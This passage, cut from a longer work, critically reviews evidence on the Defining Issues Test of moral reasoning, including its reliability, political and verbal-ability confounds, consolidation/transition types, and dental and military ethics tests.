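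Scores also rise as people go through college. A review of a dozen studies with 755 students found an effect size of 0.80. If scores are normally distributed, the average senior scores higher than about 79% of first-year students. In one of the larger studies, with 263 students, the average P score rose from 36 to 46. These gains could reflect what students learned in class, whom they met or four more years of life.

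Teaching studies provide better evidence about causes. In a review of more than 50 studies, classes that discussed dilemmas had an effect size of 0.41, while comparison groups had one of 0.09. As with Kohlberg's discussion classes, we can't tell whether the cases or the classmates' arguments caused the gain. The score also does not show whether students decide new cases any better.

The test's reliability is in the upper 0.70s to low 0.80s, both across stories and on retesting. That is adequate for comparing groups but not very precise for one person. With a reliability of 0.80 and the spread of scores in the mixed sample, the standard error is nearly 8 points. The person who scored 36 could easily have a true score of 30 or 42, a difference larger than the average gain over four years of college in the study of 263 students. A reliability of 0.76 across six stories also implies that scores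 on any two stories correlate at only about 0.35, so the overall score hides a good deal of variation between cases.

All these results concern which reasons people prefer. Rest's group also reports significant links between these preferences and 32 of 47 measures of behaviour and professional decisions, but the most direct evidence about applying a principle comes from a questionnaire about rights. Irene Getz, another Minnesota researcher, wrote 40 statements for it. Ten are platitudes that nearly everybody accepts, such as that free speech should be a basic human right. The other 30 concern disputed cases, such as banning books by people who had been involved in "un-American activities".

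Someone who agrees with both of these statements either hasn't extended the principle to the case or thinks something else outweighs it. In the mixed sample, people with higher DIT scores supported rights more in the disputed cases, with correlations of about 0.50. This is good evidence that people who prefer postconventional reasons also tend to apply a widely shared principle more broadly, but weaker evidence that they apply it well. Getz chose the 30 statements from a longer list because they best separated members of an organisation known for defending civil liberties from a group that defended them selectively, so a high score on them means agreeing with the civil libertarians.

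### Does the test measure politics?

Emler's objection that Stages 4 and 5 differ in politics also applies to the DIT. In 1983, he and two colleagues wrote that moral reasoning and political attitude are "by and large one and the same thing". Plenty of evidence connects the two. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) count 37 significant associations between DIT scores and liberal attitudes, most with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60.

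To test whether the DIT helps predict views on rights once politics is taken into account, they surveyed a church with a liberal reputation and a Baptist church with a conservative one, both in the same Minnesota neighbourhood. The 96 members who gave complete answers took the DIT and Getz's questionnaire, and reported their political identity and religious beliefs. DIT scores, politics and religion each improved the prediction of views on rights, and together they accounted for about 62% of the variance. In the later sample of 200, they accounted for only about a third, but the DIT was the strongest of the three predictors. N2 still correlated with views on rights at 0.51 after Rest and colleagues controlled for politics and religion.

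This refutes the claim that the test only measures whether people call themselves liberal, but it doesn't refute Emler's broader claim, because the researchers measured politics with a single five-point question. Two people who both choose the middle of the scale can disagree sharply about free speech. The DIT might be measuring that kind of political difference, and the views it predicts are also political.

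By the end of the 1990s, Emler and his colleagues had narrowed the objection, holding that the Stage 4 items reflect political attitudes but the Stage 5 items reflect something else. The narrower objection still applies to the P score, because each ranking has only four places. If someone drops the law-and-order items for political reasons, postconventional items may take their places and raise P, even though the person values those items no more than before.

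Narvaez and Bock cite Lawrence's 1987 finding that fundamentalist seminarians had the Postconventional schema available but set it aside, preferring Maintaining Norms statements that were closer to their religious beliefs. Their low P scores reflected religious commitment, not an inability to understand postconventional reasoning. The P score alone can't distinguish such a person from someone who has never thought beyond the existing rules.

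### Comparing political groups and cultures

More recent research has used a shorter "behavioural" version of the test, with three stories. After each story, people answer eight questions, each by choosing among three reasons, one for each schema. Choi, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring moral reasoning using moral dilemmas*, gave it to 353 American college students and found no item that favoured either gender. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (2025) used the same version and cites later tests that also found no biased items across political and religious groups. Those tests involved more than 1,400 students at one public university in the southern United States.

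Researchers test for this kind of bias by comparing people from different groups who have the same underlying level, as estimated from all their answers. If Republicans choose the postconventional answer to one question less often than Democrats at the same level, something about that question probably puts them off. This method can find an unfair question, but it can't rule out Emler's objection, because if every question measured liberalism equally well, Republicans and Democrats at the same level would be equally liberal and no question would stand out.

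There is less evidence on whether scores mean the same across cultures. *The influence of moral reasoning on adolescent decision-making and stress responses* (2025) used a Chinese version of the DIT2. One of the test's original developers had supervised the translation and a check that the dilemmas would mean the same to Chinese participants. Without that work the scores would be hard to interpret, but a good translation doesn't establish that a score of 40 means the same in China as in Minnesota. Researchers would have to compare the answers item by item across the two countries, and neither of these 2025 papers does so.

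### Does it measure verbal ability?

Cheryl Sanders and two colleagues proposed a different explanation in 1995, calling the DIT "simply another way of measuring verbal ability". This would explain why scores rise with education, especially as the items are short and cryptic.

Rest and colleagues replied that they had been checking for this since the 1970s. After they controlled for general ability, DIT scores still correlated at 0.51 with a test of moral comprehension and at 0.36 with libertarian political attitudes. The comprehension test also requires reading, so the first correlation could partly reflect verbal skills that the ability test missed. The second is harder for Sanders to explain, because good readers have no obvious reason to be more tolerant.

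Emler could explain this. Rest's group fairly complained that each critic accounts for one finding and ignores the rest. But the two objections are compatible, so someone could argue that the DIT measures a mixture of verbal ability and liberalism. To test this, researchers would need to control for both at once. In the sample of 200, Rest's group controlled for politics and religion in one analysis and for education in another, but did not measure verbal ability. Controlling for education reduced the correlation between the new DIT and views on rights to 0.28. Rest's group also argued that neither critic could explain why people between two schemas answer less consistently.

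### Are the stages in the right order?

The scoring assumes that Stage 5 items are more advanced than Stage 4 items, and so on down. Hofmann and colleagues tested 234 people and failed to replicate an earlier study. The oldest group in the earlier study consisted of seminarians and doctoral students in moral philosophy, who may have scored highly because of their vocation rather than their age. Hofmann and colleagues replaced them with adults who were mostly graduate students in education.

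Hofmann and colleagues calculated each person's average rating for the items at each stage. If the stages form a sequence, ratings of neighbouring stages should correlate more strongly than ratings of distant ones. But Stage 2 ratings correlated almost as strongly with Stage 6 (0.34) as with Stage 3 (0.40). When the researchers tried to place all the stages on one scale, one kind of Stage 5 item came out below Stage 2, and the three age groups had almost identical average scores. They took these results as evidence against the test more than against Kohlberg's theory.

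Their use of average ratings may have been part of the problem. Some people rate almost everything as important, which raises all the correlations and can hide an order among them. The N2 formula avoids this by comparing each person's high-stage ratings with the same person's low-stage ratings.

*Stages of moral judgment development* analysed 55,319 cases and did find the expected order. It used item response theory, a statistical method that places people and items on a common scale, to estimate how far along the scale people typically are when they begin to choose items of a given stage. Because it had more than 200 times as many cases as Hofmann had, it is much better evidence about whether an order exists in the averages.

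The order of the stages doesn't show what the scale measures. If education made people more liberal and Stage 5 items appealed to liberals, the stages could appear in the same order. The researchers also found that the difficulty of a stage depended on the dilemma. A person may have to be further along the scale to favour Stage 5 reasons in one dilemma than in another, even though the stages are in the right order overall. This finding is closer to Rest's view than to Kohlberg's.

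### Recognition without understanding

The DIT grew out of Rest's doctoral research, published in 1973. He compared how participants restated arguments from each of Kohlberg's stages, rated how convincing those arguments were, and gave their own reasons in an interview. As in Rest's experiments with Kohlberg and Turiel, participants preferred the highest stage they could understand. But they found restating the arguments so burdensome that Rest dropped that task, which had tested understanding directly, and built the DIT from the rating task.

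Narvaez and Bock conclude that people first come to prefer a new kind of reasoning, then understand it, and only later produce it themselves. The DIT detects the preference, while Kohlberg's interview requires people to produce the reasoning, which would explain why postconventional thinking is common on the DIT and rare in the interview. However, if preference comes first, some people with high DIT scores don't yet understand the reasons they have chosen. This would make the objection partly right, and it is hard to reconcile with Rest's finding that people preferred the highest stage they could *understand*.

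Rest's group had some evidence about the size of the gap between liking a principle and understanding it. In their comprehension test, people read 11 short moral arguments and chose which of four sentences best summarised each one. P scores correlated with comprehension at 0.67 among 140 people ranging from junior high school to graduate school, but at only 0.34 among 96 people aged 25 to 28. Sampling a narrower range of people usually lowers a correlation, but the second figure is the better guide to adults of about the same age. With a correlation that low, many of them could like a principle more than they understand it.

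Narvaez and Bock, like Rest, defend testing recognition by arguing that people know things they can't explain, just as a world-class athlete can be a terrible coach. That is true, but we know the athlete can play because we have watched the matches, and the DIT gives us no comparable evidence that someone judges cases well. Two people might both rank the question about total good first in Mustaq's story. One thinks stealing would do the most good, because a family would survive and the rich man would hardly notice. The other thinks the rest of the village would steal too and the food would run out within a week. Both get four points, even though at least one of them has misjudged the case.

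## Why some people judge more consistently than others

Some people's DIT scores vary more from story to story than others' do. Rest and colleagues attributed this difference to whether one schema dominates a person's thinking. During consolidation, people clearly prefer one schema's reasons, so they apply the same standard to every dilemma. During transition, they use several schemas about equally and have no settled standard. According to the theory, people alternate between consolidation and transition as they develop, so they should become less consistent for a while each time they move from one schema towards the next.

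### The six types

Rest's group sorted people by two features: the schema whose items they rate highest on average, and whether they are in consolidation or transition. This gives six types, numbered in the order in which people should pass through them:

| Dominant schema | Consolidated | Transitional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Interests | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Maintaining Norms | Type 4 | Type 3 |
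| Postconventional | Type 6 | Type 5 |

The order of the types fits other signs of development. Type correlates with education in the 0.50s, with age in the 0.40s and with N2, the test's main developmental score, in the 0.70s. *About the DIT*, the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's current guide to the test, lists seven types, of which 1, 4 and 7 are consolidated, so the type numbers in recent studies don't always match the ones used here.

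To separate consolidation from transition, Rest's group adapted a score that Georg Lind had devised. It compares how much a person's ratings differ between schemas with how much they differ within each schema. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate two items from each schema, with 5 for great importance:

| | Personal Interests | Maintaining Norms | Postconventional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
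| Ben | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |

Ana and Ben give the same six ratings, which average 3, and the squared distances from that average add up to 10. Ana's averages for the three schemas are 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Differences between these averages account for 9 of the 10 points of variation, and differences within schemas account for 1, a ratio of 9. Ben's averages are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, so differences between schemas account for only 1 point and differences within them for 9, a ratio of one ninth. Both rate postconventional items highest on average, but Ana looks like type 6 and Ben like type 5.

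The real score covers all 72 items of the original test, and Rest's group counted a questionnaire as consolidated if it scored above 15.705. The three decimal places suggest that this cut-off was presumably calculated from a sample of scores and not derived from the theory. People just above and just below it hardly differ, so the six types are convenient divisions of a continuous scale.

### Consistency in 40,000 questionnaires

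Rest's group then looked at more than 40,000 completed questionnaires, and at a second sample, to see whether people in consolidation found the dilemmas easier. They used four measures:

- Undecided choices. This is the number of stories, out of six, in which a person ticks "can't decide" when asked what the character should do.
- Variation in N2 across stories. Someone who scores 40 on every story has none. Someone who alternates between 10 and 70 has a great deal, although the average is the same.
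- Mismatch between ratings and rankings. This is high for people who rank a postconventional question first but don't rate postconventional questions in general much above the simpler ones.
- Fit between ratings and chosen action, or the utilizer score. Someone who thinks it very important to uphold the community's laws should say that Heinz must not steal the drug. Someone who cares most about what a loving husband would naturally do should say that he may.

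On all four measures, and in both samples, the consolidated types were more decisive and consistent than the transitional ones. The differences remained statistically significant after Rest's group controlled for N2, but the group does not say how large they were. Even a very small difference can be significant in a sample this large. If half of 40,000 people were in consolidation, a difference of a fiftieth of a standard deviation would be significant.

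People in type 5 are on average older and better educated than people in type 4, but they did worse on all four measures. People in type 6, which is more advanced, did better than those in type 5. If consistency depended only on education or reading skill, it should rise steadily from one type to the next. Rest's group had predicted the dip because people in type 5 mix Maintaining Norms and Postconventional reasons too evenly for either to dominate.

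People who judge consistently can still reach different verdicts. People in Types 4 and 6 both found the dilemmas relatively easy, but they disagreed about public issues such as abortion and gay rights. Rest and colleagues wrote a year later that consolidation in any schema, including Personal Interests, goes with ease and consistency. Someone who always asks what each character stands to gain may therefore judge more consistently than someone who is beginning to doubt whether the law is fair.

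### How much of the result is built into the questionnaire?

The types and the four measures all come from the same answers, so some of the association between them may result from how they are calculated. How much of it does so depends on the measure.

Variation across stories overlaps heavily with the consolidation score. Suppose Carla rates the postconventional items 5 in three stories and 2 in the other three. These differences within one schema lower her consolidation score and also make her N2 vary between stories. The claim that people in transition vary more from story to story is therefore partly circular. Controlling for N2 does not remove the overlap, because it adjusts for Carla's average level and not for how much her ratings vary around it. Someone who rated every postconventional item 3.5 could have much the same N2.

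For the mismatch measure, the control may even make the problem worse. N2 is the sum of a part based on rankings, R, and a weighted part based on ratings, D. The mismatch is in effect R − D. Among people with the same N2, R must equal N2 − D, so:

Mismatch = R − D = N2 − 2D

With N2 held constant, the mismatch depends only on D, which rises as a person rates postconventional items further above Personal Interests items. For anyone who prefers postconventional items, a wide gap between the two ratings lowers the mismatch and also raises the consolidation score. Type 6 should therefore look more consistent than type 5 whether or not the theory is true. D is negative for people who prefer Personal Interests items, so a wider gap raises the mismatch in type 1, and the arithmetic can't explain why type 1 also did well.

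D also leaves out the Maintaining Norms items, which the consolidation score includes, so controlling for N2 can't remove differences in how clearly people separate those items from the rest. Those differences are much of what distinguishes type 4 from type 3.

The overlap is simpler for the utilizer score. If someone rates nearly every item 3, the ratings favour neither choice, so they will fit poorly with whatever the person decides.

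Undecided choices are the best of the four measures because they don't depend on anyone's ratings. The result still has more than one explanation. A person in a hurry may rate the items haphazardly and tick "can't decide" to get to the next page. Haphazard ratings would put that person in a transitional type and worsen the other three measures too. The dip at type 5 doesn't rule this out, because educated people can also be in a hurry, and Rest's group put people in type 5 because those people did not separate the items clearly. Another person may see serious reasons on both sides, rate them all highly and decline to choose, which may be good judgement.

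People may also have a settled standard that does not match the three schemas. Richards and Davison argued in 1992 that Rest's group had misclassified dozens of items for conservative religious people. If they were right, a devout person could apply one standard throughout, rate items grouped under the same schema very differently, and be scored as in transition. Rest and colleagues replied that a wrong grouping would have produced a meaningless jumble of numbers, and that their grouping followed a statistical analysis of more than 44,000 questionnaires. This is a good reply for the sample as a whole but a weaker one for a religious minority, because a grouping that fits most people can produce orderly averages while misdescribing the rest.

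Researchers could remove most of the arithmetical link between classification and consistency by using three of the stories to classify people and the other three to measure their consistency. Careless people would presumably be careless on both halves, so measuring how long people took would also help.

### Consolidation or competence?

Lind, by contrast, thought his score measured moral competence itself, which should grow as people develop rather than rise and fall.

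In Lind's questionnaire, people rate arguments for and against a decision. Suppose two people think Heinz should steal the drug. One rates every argument for stealing high and every argument against it low. This person gets a low score for judging the arguments by which side they support. The other rates a thoughtful argument against stealing above a crude argument for it, and gets a higher score. In slides on the test, Lind describes low scorers as using arguments to defend a decision they have already made, and high scorers as using the moral quality of arguments to examine it.

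Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, traces this idea to Kohlberg's early definition of moral competence as the capacity to judge by inner principles and act accordingly. He objects that the DIT instead scores people by an external standard, the researchers' view of which reasons are better. He also objects that the DIT contains no moral task and that adding up separate items loses the structure of a person's judgements.

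The complaint about the missing task seems right, and it suggests that the two readings may be compatible. Lind's questionnaire requires people to admit that an opponent has a good argument, which is difficult. Most DIT items are questions that do not openly take a side, so Ana can get a high consolidation score without conceding anything to someone who disagrees with her. A similar formula could therefore measure competence in Lind's test and only the dominance of one schema in Rest's.

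Lind's reading also implies that people who consistently put personal interests first are morally competent, because they too score highly on a measure of this kind. Few of us would call them that. Lind can answer that he treats the principles people prefer and their ability to judge by them as separate aspects of morality. But then someone could become very competent at applying a poor principle, which fits badly with the claim that the two aspects develop together.

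Rest and colleagues tried Lind's index on DIT data and found it no better than the older P score at tasks such as distinguishing educational groups. We would expect this if the index measures a phase that people enter and leave. But they had not written the DIT's items for Lind's purpose, so this is not a fair test of his index. The low scores in type 5 can't settle what the index measures either, because a low score is what puts someone in type 5. As the same person develops, the score should mostly rise if it measures competence, but rise and fall if it measures consolidation.

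### Does maturity make people more or less consistent?

Krebs and Denton predicted that people become less consistent as they mature. If people keep their old forms of reasoning, someone who has reached Stage 2 can use two forms, one stage apart, while someone who has reached Stage 5 can use five, up to four stages apart. The more mature person can therefore vary more, and has good reason to if simple problems need only simple reasoning.

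This contradicts the theory of consolidation less directly than it might seem to, because Rest's group did not claim that consistency rises steadily. Both Rest's group and Krebs and Denton would expect type 5 to be less consistent than type 4. They disagree about type 6, the most developed type. According to Krebs and Denton, its members should have the widest range of reasoning, but on the DIT they are more consistent than type 5. In Dawson and Kay's interviews, people at the higher stages also had less scattered scores than people at the lowest, though faults in the scoring manual probably explain some of that difference.

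The evidence on the two sides comes from very different tasks. The original DIT's six stories concern a theft, an escaped prisoner, a censored school newspaper, a doctor asked to end a patient's suffering, a job applicant from a minority, and students occupying a building. Nearly all involve laws, authorities or official roles, and the reader has nothing to gain in any of them. In the experiments by Krebs's group, people judged Kohlberg's dilemmas and then cases about drunk driving or the sale of a business, which differ much more from Kohlberg's dilemmas than the DIT stories do from one another.

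People pick reasons from a list on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) but have to think of their own in an interview, where they may stop at the first one that seems good enough. A woman could rank postconventional questions first in all six DIT stories and then tell an interviewer that she took a taxi home after drinking because she might have lost her licence if she had driven. Rest would be right to call her consistent because her rankings were similar across the stories, and Krebs would be right to call her flexible because she reasoned differently in the interview.

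A better test would change one of these things at a time. Researchers could write DIT items about drunk driving and give them to people already classified on the usual stories. If people in type 6 still chose postconventional reasons, the variation that Krebs found would mostly reflect which reasons come to mind. If they switched to reasons about fines and licences even with postconventional ones listed, and switched more than people in type 4 did, Krebs and Denton's prediction would look right. I suspect some people of every type would switch, because a quiet dinner followed by a short drive doesn't obviously raise a question about how society should be organised.

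### Following people through the cycle

The 40,000 questionnaires came from different people, so they can't show that anyone moves from consolidation to transition and back. Thoma and Rest (1999), in *The relationship between moral decision making and patterns of consolidation and transition*, came closer by adding longitudinal samples to cross-sectional ones. They found that people relied on the reasons in the DIT most during consolidation and least during transition, and that this reliance grew as people moved into consolidation. A lasting difference between careful and careless people can't easily explain a change within the same person. But flatter ratings still leave less for a person's decisions to agree with, which could lower measured reliance even if the person's way of deciding hasn't changed.

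The best evidence for the cycle comes from a study that used Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview rather than the DIT. In *The consolidation/transition model in moral reasoning development*, Walker (2001) reports on 64 children and adolescents who took the interview once a year for five years. The model predicted that children were about to advance when their reasoning was spread over several stages and more of it lay above their most common stage than below. The results supported both this prediction and the cyclical pattern.

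Part of the prediction could come true even if development were perfectly smooth. If a girl has 45% of her reasoning at Stage 2 and 40% at Stage 3, a shift of just 3 percentage points from Stage 2 to Stage 3 makes Stage 3 her most common stage. A girl with 70% at Stage 2 and 20% at Stage 3 would need a shift of more than 25 points, so we would expect the first girl to "advance" sooner. A small scoring error could produce the same result. Walker used Bayesian methods to allow for such errors, but these don't rule out smooth development. The finding of a *cycle* is harder to explain by smooth development, as long as reasoning becomes concentrated again after each advance. But five annual interviews cover only four years, in which a child might move less than half a stage, so probably few of the children completed a whole cycle.

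If people are revising their standards during transition, they should also be easier to teach then. *Consistency and Inconsistency in Adolescents' Moral Reasoning* (1997) tested this with 52 boys aged 15, divided by how mixed their reasoning was on the DIT. Inconsistent boys who received the experimental teaching advanced. Consistent boys who received it also changed, but in a different way, as the researchers had predicted, and the effect of the teaching method depended significantly on how consistent the boys had been. The study was small, with about 13 boys in each of its four groups if the groups were equal, and it was only quasi-experimental. But consistency at the start predicted how the boys later responded to teaching, which none of the four measures taken from a single questionnaire can show.

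If the co-development claim is right, we would expect something similar. The dentist who has just stopped thinking of consent as a signature will probably apply her new idea to some patients and her old one to others until she has worked through more cases. Her inconsistency would then be part of how her principle improves. The boys' results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which boys with no firm preference are easily persuaded by whichever argument a teacher presents as better.

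Matthew Mayhew and Ernest Pascarella found a similar pattern among first-year college students. According to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin, students in transition were more likely than others to gain in moral reasoning from courses, activities outside class and good teaching. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since a student who already ranks postconventional questions first in nearly every story can hardly score any higher on the test. Comparing students in transition with those consolidated in the Maintaining Norms schema would avoid that problem, because both groups have plenty of room to improve.

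## Studies of professional judgement and conduct

Much of the evidence on whether people with more developed principles also judge cases better comes from dental students at the University of Minnesota. Muriel Bebeau, who taught them ethics for over twenty years, tracked their progress with the DIT. But the DIT's questions are about society as a whole, and a student could learn a lot about confidentiality in four years without ranking the questions about Heinz any differently. She and Stephen Thoma, another of Rest's colleagues, therefore wrote a test of intermediate concepts, the ideas between general principles and professional codes. Bebeau and Thoma (1999) recommended in *"Intermediate" Concepts and the Connection to Moral Education* that other professions write their own tests.

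### Scoring answers against experts

The dental test has five stories, each about one intermediate concept, such as informed consent. As Bebeau (2008) explains in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, each story comes with a list of things the dentist might do and a list of reasons for doing them. People rate every item, then rank the three most appropriate and the two most inappropriate. Their score depends on how far they agree with a panel of established dentists with some training in ethics.

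Suppose one story were about the dentist who left the tip of a file in a patient's tooth. The actions might include telling the patient before he leaves and telling him only if the tooth starts to hurt. The reasons might include that the patient could want to see a specialist, and that he might sue if he found out later. A student who would tell the patient for fear of being sued would probably agree with the panel about the action but not about the reason. A high score also requires recognising the bad options, but Bebeau notes that professionals quite often choose as the worst option one that the experts think is best.

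Unlike the DIT's main scores, the dental test's score counts the choice of action, so it measures more directly how people apply principles. Its reliability, in the 0.70s and low 0.80s, is about the same as the DIT's. Final-year dental students score higher than beginning dental students, who score higher than first-year college students. The older students have clearly learned something, but it might be how to reason about patients or only what dentists approve of.

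### Principles and cases among 730 students

Bebeau reports scores on the dental cases for 730 final-year students from nine classes, grouped by their type on the DIT. Students consolidated in the Postconventional schema, about half of the total, scored highest, followed by those consolidated in Maintaining Norms and then those in transition between the two schemas. The 83 students in the three lowest types, where Personal Interests reasons still play a large part, scored much lower than everyone else.

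The dip in scores during transition is better evidence for Rest's theory of consolidation than the 40,000 DIT questionnaires, because here the types and the scores come from different tests. The dip could still be due to careless students who rushed through both tests.

Bebeau calls the correlation between the two tests moderate. The published F statistic of 16.56 implies that a student's type accounts for about 12% of the variation in case scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. Differences in education can't easily explain the correlation, because all these students were finishing the same course, but differences in reading ability or effort could.

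With a correlation of 0.35 and normally distributed scores, about 39% of the people in the top half on one test would be in the bottom half on the other. Measurement error causes some of these mismatches, but if both tests have a reliability of 0.80, the figure for true scores would still be about 36%. The co-development claim predicts that lasting mismatches are rare. One round of testing can't show whether mismatches last, and a student slightly below the class average may still judge cases well. But these figures don't support the claim that the two abilities develop together.

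### What happened when the school reduced its ethics teaching

Between 1982 and 2000, students had 45 hours of ethics teaching over four years, with small-group work and individual feedback. Among 1,207 students who graduated in those years, the share consolidated in the Postconventional schema rose from 42% at entry to 59% at graduation. The school had no control group, so Bebeau and Thoma compared the gains with those in the earlier review of teaching studies, in which students who had not discussed dilemmas barely improved.

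In 2000, and again from 2003 to 2007, the school drastically changed the teaching in the third and fourth years and reduced the hours, which created a rough, unplanned test of the full course. Bebeau reports that students who missed the full course left with DIT scores like those of entering students, and some scored lower than when they had arrived. Scores on the dental cases also fell.

Principles and case judgement therefore declined together, as the co-development claim predicts. But the course had taught both, so losing it could have lowered both even if they were separate skills. The students were changing too. Bebeau and Thoma found that entering classes had for years been scoring lower on the DIT and using more Personal Interests reasoning. Such students might have done worse on the dental cases after any course.

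### Teenagers and the reasons for being honest

Thoma, Derryberry and Crowson published a version for adolescents in 2013, with seven dilemmas about virtues such as honesty and courage. Students who misbehaved at school scored lower on it than others, and so did those who relied on Personal Interests reasons on the DIT.

David Walker, Thoma and colleagues (2017), in *Adolescent Moral Judgement*, gave three of the dilemmas to 4,053 pupils aged 14 and 15 in 31 British schools. (Lawrence Walker, who interviewed children every year, is a different researcher.) In one dilemma, a pupil decides whether to report classmates for cheating. In another, a gymnast considers standing up to her coach, and in the third, a pupil chooses between a school trip and preparing for a maths exam.

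Scores could run from −100, for no agreement with the experts, to 100. The average was 43, which Walker and colleagues considered low and which is lower than in American samples. If every choice either matched the panel's or contradicted it, a score of 43 would mean that about 71% matched, so it is better than a test mark of 43%. The average was 63 for the dilemma about the exam, 44 for the one about the gymnast and 20 for the one about cheating. These differences are hard to interpret as changes in how pupils reason, because the panel's answers may have been more obvious in some stories than in others.

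Pupils were better at choosing the best actions (51) than the best reasons (41). In *Assessing ethical reasoning among junior British army officers*, Arthur and Walker report a similar but smaller gap among 242 officers who took a military version. These gaps could arise because people learn to judge cases before they grasp the principles behind their judgements, much as Toulmin's commissioners agreed about five-year-olds before they could agree why. They could also arise from the test items, because whoever writes them decides how hard each list is. If the bad reasons sound more plausible than the bad actions, people will do worse on reasons whatever order they learn in.

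The link with the DIT is also harder to interpret because, as Walker and colleagues observe, the inappropriate items tend to favour the character's own interests. Someone who dislikes selfish reasons will therefore score higher on both tests without having to apply a principle. If the dental items are similar, some of the correlation among the 730 students comes from this overlap. Researchers could reduce the overlap by comparing DIT scores only with people's choices of action.

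Thoma, Walker and colleagues found in *Adolescents' Application of the Virtues Across Five Cultural Contexts* that older adolescents did better than younger ones, in a sample of 9,112 people aged 12 to 20 from North Macedonia, Mexico, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. British pupils who said their grades were mostly better than their classmates' averaged 49, while those who said theirs were somewhat lower averaged 28, so part of the improvement with age may come from general progress in reading and schoolwork.

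### Good judgement or professional socialisation?

A high score on any of these tests means that a person agrees with a panel of professionals, and a whole panel can be wrong. In 1961, the American psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. If the doctors in Oken's survey had been the experts for a medical test in 1961, a student who wanted to tell the patient would have lost marks.

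In some years, up to 30% of Bebeau's class complained that she was "imposing her values" and wanted them to repeat her views in the exam. She suggests that these students were at an earlier stage of development, at which people see a profession's expectations as an intrusion. That may be true of many of them, but a teacher could explain any student's disagreement this way, and a test score cannot distinguish an immature objection from a good one.

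The military test raises the same question more openly. Arthur and Walker describe the officers' answers as consistent with Army values and with "Army excellence", so an officer could do well by knowing what the Army expects. Yet training at the same academy doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Soldiers of Character*, a report on the research from the University of Birmingham's Jubilee Centre, infantry and artillery officers scored lower than officers in other branches in the period after their training at Sandhurst. They might have judged worse, or picked up different expectations from their regiments.

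Postconventional dental students scored higher than those in the Maintaining Norms schema, which suggests that the tests measure more than conformity. If students scored well by absorbing the profession's customs, the Maintaining Norms students should have done at least as well, since they think a rule should be followed simply because it is established. But the panel had studied ethics and probably preferred the same kinds of reasons as the postconventional students, which may explain part of those students' advantage.

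A fairer test would use cases in which a profession's habits conflict with its principles. The dentist who used to write "watch" in the notes and tell the patient nothing was following a habit that her colleagues might share. If a panel that included patients and ethicists from outside dentistry objected to this habit, students who agreed with the panel would be showing something other than loyalty to the profession. The test could also use a problem so new that the profession has no custom for it yet.

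### Four ways to fail with sound principles

Even someone who would choose the right answer from a list may not act on it. In 1983, Rest proposed that moral behaviour depends on four components, and that a person can fail at any of them. The dentist with the broken file could go wrong in these ways, although her principle about informed consent is sound:

- **Sensitivity.** She doesn't notice that there is a moral question. She regards the broken tip as a technical complication, deals with it competently and moves on to the next patient.
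- **Judgement.** She sees the question but answers it badly. She persuades herself that telling the patient would only worry him, and that sparing him worry is what respect for patients requires.
- **Motivation.** She knows she should tell him, but other things matter more to her. The practice is new and she can't afford a bad review.
- **Character.** She means to tell him, but he is in a hurry and looks annoyed, so she puts it off. Or she does tell him, so clumsily that he leaves thinking she has ruined the tooth.

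The last component includes practical skill as well as courage. Rest's group thought that all four components were necessary for moral action, but did not think of them as successive steps, since someone might act on impulse and only then notice what was at stake.

The DIT measures part of the second component, and the tests of intermediate concepts measure another part. Both present people with an identified problem and a list of considerations, so neither shows whether they would have noticed the problem themselves.

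### Noticing that there is a problem

Bebeau developed the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test to measure whether dental students notice ethical issues that nobody points out to them. Students listen to a recorded drama, such as a conversation between a dentist and a patient. When the recording stops, the student takes the dentist's part and says what they would say in that situation. An interviewer then asks how they understood it. Raters score the transcript for whether the student recognised what was special about the patient and what the dentist was responsible for, regardless of whether the proposed solution was good.

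Researchers had described as many as nineteen tests of ethical sensitivity by 2008, but Bebeau considered only three extensively validated: her own, a version about elderly patients, and one about racial and gender intolerance in schools.

Di You, a doctoral student at Minnesota, compared measures of all four components in 120 dental students. They had taken the sensitivity test, the DIT, a questionnaire about a dentist's responsibilities, and exercises in which they planned how to handle difficult patients and colleagues. The correlations among the measures ranged from 0.004 to 0.26, so a student's DIT score predicted at most about 7% of the variation in how well they noticed ethical problems.

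You and Bebeau took this as support for Rest's view that the components are distinct. Noisy measures would also produce low correlations, and at least one of these was probably noisy. Students could revise their answers to the planning exercises to improve their grade, which would have brought the scores closer together. The students were also a fairly uniform group, as all were training at the same dental school. Still, even if both tests had a reliability of only 0.70, correcting for unreliability would raise the highest correlation to just 0.37.

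This matters for the co-development claim because people can't apply a principle to a problem they haven't noticed. If noticing counts as part of applying principles, the evidence from Minnesota suggests that principles and application are only weakly connected. That evidence fits Günther's view that someone may have excellent norms but be poor at noticing when they matter better than it fits Richardson's view that a principle develops with each use.

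### Does better moral judgement lead to better conduct?

Rest and colleagues cite an early review in which DIT scores were significantly linked to 32 of 47 measures of conduct. Chance alone would produce only two or three such results, so the link is real unless researchers left a great many nonsignificant results unreported. The count doesn't measure the strength of the link, but it allows a rough estimate. If every study had 100 participants and the same true correlation, that correlation would have to be about 0.24 for 32 of 47 results to reach significance. With 50 participants each, it would have to be about 0.34.

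The psychologist Augusto Blasi had reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), a review of research that used several tests of moral reasoning. About three quarters of some 75 studies found that people who reasoned at a higher level behaved better. Delinquents reasoned less maturely than others, and higher reasoning tended to go with honesty and helping. He found little evidence that postconventional people resist pressure to conform better than others. Kohlberg's report that most Stage 6 participants defied Milgram's experimenter therefore seems to be an exception, and it involved very few people.

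Later meta-analyses give effect sizes, mostly for crime. Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies in *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (2006) and found that delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgement than other young people. If we picked one of each at random, the delinquent would have the lower score about 70% of the time. The difference was large for those in custody, but prison itself may lower people's reasoning, or the reasoning they show to researchers.

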